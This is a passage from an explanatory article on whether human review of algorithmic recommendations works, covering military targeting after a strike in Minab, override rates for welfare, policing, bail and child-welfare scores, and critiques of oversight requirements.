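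Two international texts cover human judgment in more detail, but neither is legally binding. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 governments have endorsed it. It covers military AI in general, including decision support, and endorsing states pledge to train the people who use or approve these systems, partly to reduce automation bias. At the United Nations, a group of governments has been negotiating a text on lethal autonomous weapons, due by a treaty conference in November 2026. Its 2025 draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". But the draft defined these weapons as ones that select and attack targets without human intervention, so it would not cover a system that recommends a target and waits for approval. Dorsey and Bo criticise the wider legal debate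 for also leaving out such systems.

Congress took up the subject after the strike on a school in Minab. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, report that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defense bill to keep lethal force under human authority. In July, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported the committee's approval, which does not make the rules law. Such a rule may not be enough, since commanders had approved the Minab strike. Witnesses at a September hearing warned that human approval might not amount to control, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

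### How often officials overrule a score

Civilian agencies have published more than armies about what their reviewers do. All the officials in the table had the power to depart from a score or the recommendation attached to it.

| Officials | What the software assessed | How often officials departed from it |
|---|---|---|
| Polish job-centre clerks | Which of three levels of support an unemployed person should get | 0.58% |
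| Spanish police | The risk that an abuser will attack again | About 5% |
| Kentucky judges | Whether a defendant was safe to release before trial | At least 68% of recommendations to release without money bail |
| Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania | The risk to a child named in a report of neglect or abuse | About a third |

The detection rate can be no higher than the override rate divided by the base rate of error, and it reaches that maximum only if every override corrects an error. If 5 percent of the Polish profiles were wrong, clerks corrected at most 12 percent of those, but if only 0.5 percent were wrong, they could have corrected all of them. In Kentucky the override rate is so high that the maximum is useless, because the judges could have caught every error or none.

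The Polish figure comes from the Panoptykon Foundation, a civil-rights group. It reported that clerks had little time, feared their supervisors' reaction and believed the computer was objective. A clerk who disagreed might also have entered different answers in the questionnaire to get a different profile, which would not appear in a record of overrides. Poland abandoned the system in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal ruled that the criteria for profiling had to be set out in a statute.

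In Spain, the Eticas Foundation's 2022 audit of the VioGén system found that officers kept its score about 95 percent of the time. Officers could raise a score but not lower it, so the 95 percent includes any cases they thought VioGén had rated too high. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a judicial review of 98 killings of women had found that VioGén had rated 55 of them at negligible or low risk. A larger share of all women in the system get those ratings, so the women killed were more likely than average to have been rated at higher risk. The figure does not show how many of the 55 an officer could have recognised as being in danger.

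American judges have been much more willing to disagree with the scores. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson studied a Kentucky law that made release without money bail the default for defendants with low or moderate scores. If judges had followed the scores, they would have released 90 percent of defendants without money bail at the first bail decision, but they released only 29 percent. The law changed their decisions at first, but they gradually returned to their old habits.

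Officials may override a machine's recommendations at a high rate because they have goals it does not measure, rather than because they distrust it. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac examined sentencing in Virginia, where judges saw a score predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. The scores led judges to give some defendants longer sentences and others shorter ones, but there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. This was partly because judges were lenient with young defendants, whom the tool rated as high-risk because of their age. Judges often regard youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, since young people may be less to blame. The score did not measure blame, so it would be a mistake to count these decisions as errors.

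### Catching a real fault

A technical fault in Allegheny County's child welfare software produced the best evidence that officials can catch a machine's errors. Screeners there decide whether to investigate a call about a child, and the software gives each case a score from 1 to 20. For a time, the fault led it to calculate some scores from wrong data. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova later worked out the correct scores in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). They found that screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

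This is more informative than an override rate because it compares correct scores with wrong ones. The screeners had also heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so they had evidence that did not depend on the faulty calculation. Reviewers of the Minab file apparently had no comparable evidence. The study cannot show whether screeners would notice a score that was correctly calculated but misleading.

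The one-third figure in the table comes from Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022), who later studied the same county. They found that following the tool alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the investigation rates for Black and white children, and that the screeners' decisions reduced it to 9 points.

### Oversight and discrimination

Human reviewers do not always reduce discrimination. In 2025 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, an experiment with 1,400 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Participants made hiring or lending choices with advice from either an AI that discriminated or one designed to be fair. They were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Those advised by the fair AI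 showed less gender bias in their choices, although their own prejudices still had an effect.

A reviewer judging one case at a time may be unable to see discrimination, because there may be a good reason why software recommends a man over a similarly qualified woman. The pattern appears only when someone compares many decisions, which is a job for an auditor. In interviews, participants also said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that reviewers need guidance on when to override the AI. Article 14 will require that reviewers be able to override it, but these professionals already had that ability.

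### Do oversight rules make things worse?

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), argues that requiring human review can do harm. He examined 41 policies and found that they rely on people to oversee algorithms, which the evidence suggests people do badly. The requirement then makes a flawed system look safe. An agency that could not justify letting software deny benefits by itself can adopt the same software, add a reviewer and describe the software's output as advice.

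Green also argues that review lets the agency and the supplier shift blame to the official who approved the recommendation when something goes wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. Fear of blame may also discourage overrides. Amoroso and colleagues point out that an officer who wrongly overrules the software will be blamed personally, whereas one who follows it can blame the AI.

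Green wants agencies to show, before adopting an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that the planned human oversight works, and then to submit that evidence for public approval. He does not propose removing people from decisions. His proposal would address the main gap in Article 14, which requires the means of oversight but does not require anyone to test whether the oversight works. The proposal would be hard to apply to target lists, because armies keep the software and its error rates secret. A legislature could examine the evidence in closed session, but the public would have to trust its judgment.

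Defenders of human review can argue that it keeps someone accountable. A court or an inquiry can ask officials what they knew and why they approved a recommendation, and the answers may lead to the people who set the deadlines or neglected the data. This argument is persuasive only if investigators look beyond the reviewer and publish their findings. The Pentagon had not done so for Minab by late November.

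Even imperfect review stops some gross errors, as it did in Allegheny County. Australia's "robodebt" scheme shows what can happen with less review. From 2016 the government used software to estimate welfare recipients' fortnightly earnings from their annual income and demand repayment of supposed debts, with far less checking by staff than before. In 2020 it agreed to refund about 470,000 debts. The method itself was unlawful, so staff told to apply it might have approved the same debts. But staff who checked payslips, as they often had in the past, would have found that many of the debts were wrong.

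A person who appeals a decision can bring evidence that neither the software nor the first reviewer had, such as a payslip or proof of mistaken identity, so an appeal is more likely to uncover an error than a second look at the same file. Polish job-seekers had no formal way to appeal against the profiles a computer assigned them, so their main protection was a clerk who rarely disagreed with it. People on a military target list cannot appeal before a strike, and they depend entirely on someone else to look for the evidence they would have offered.
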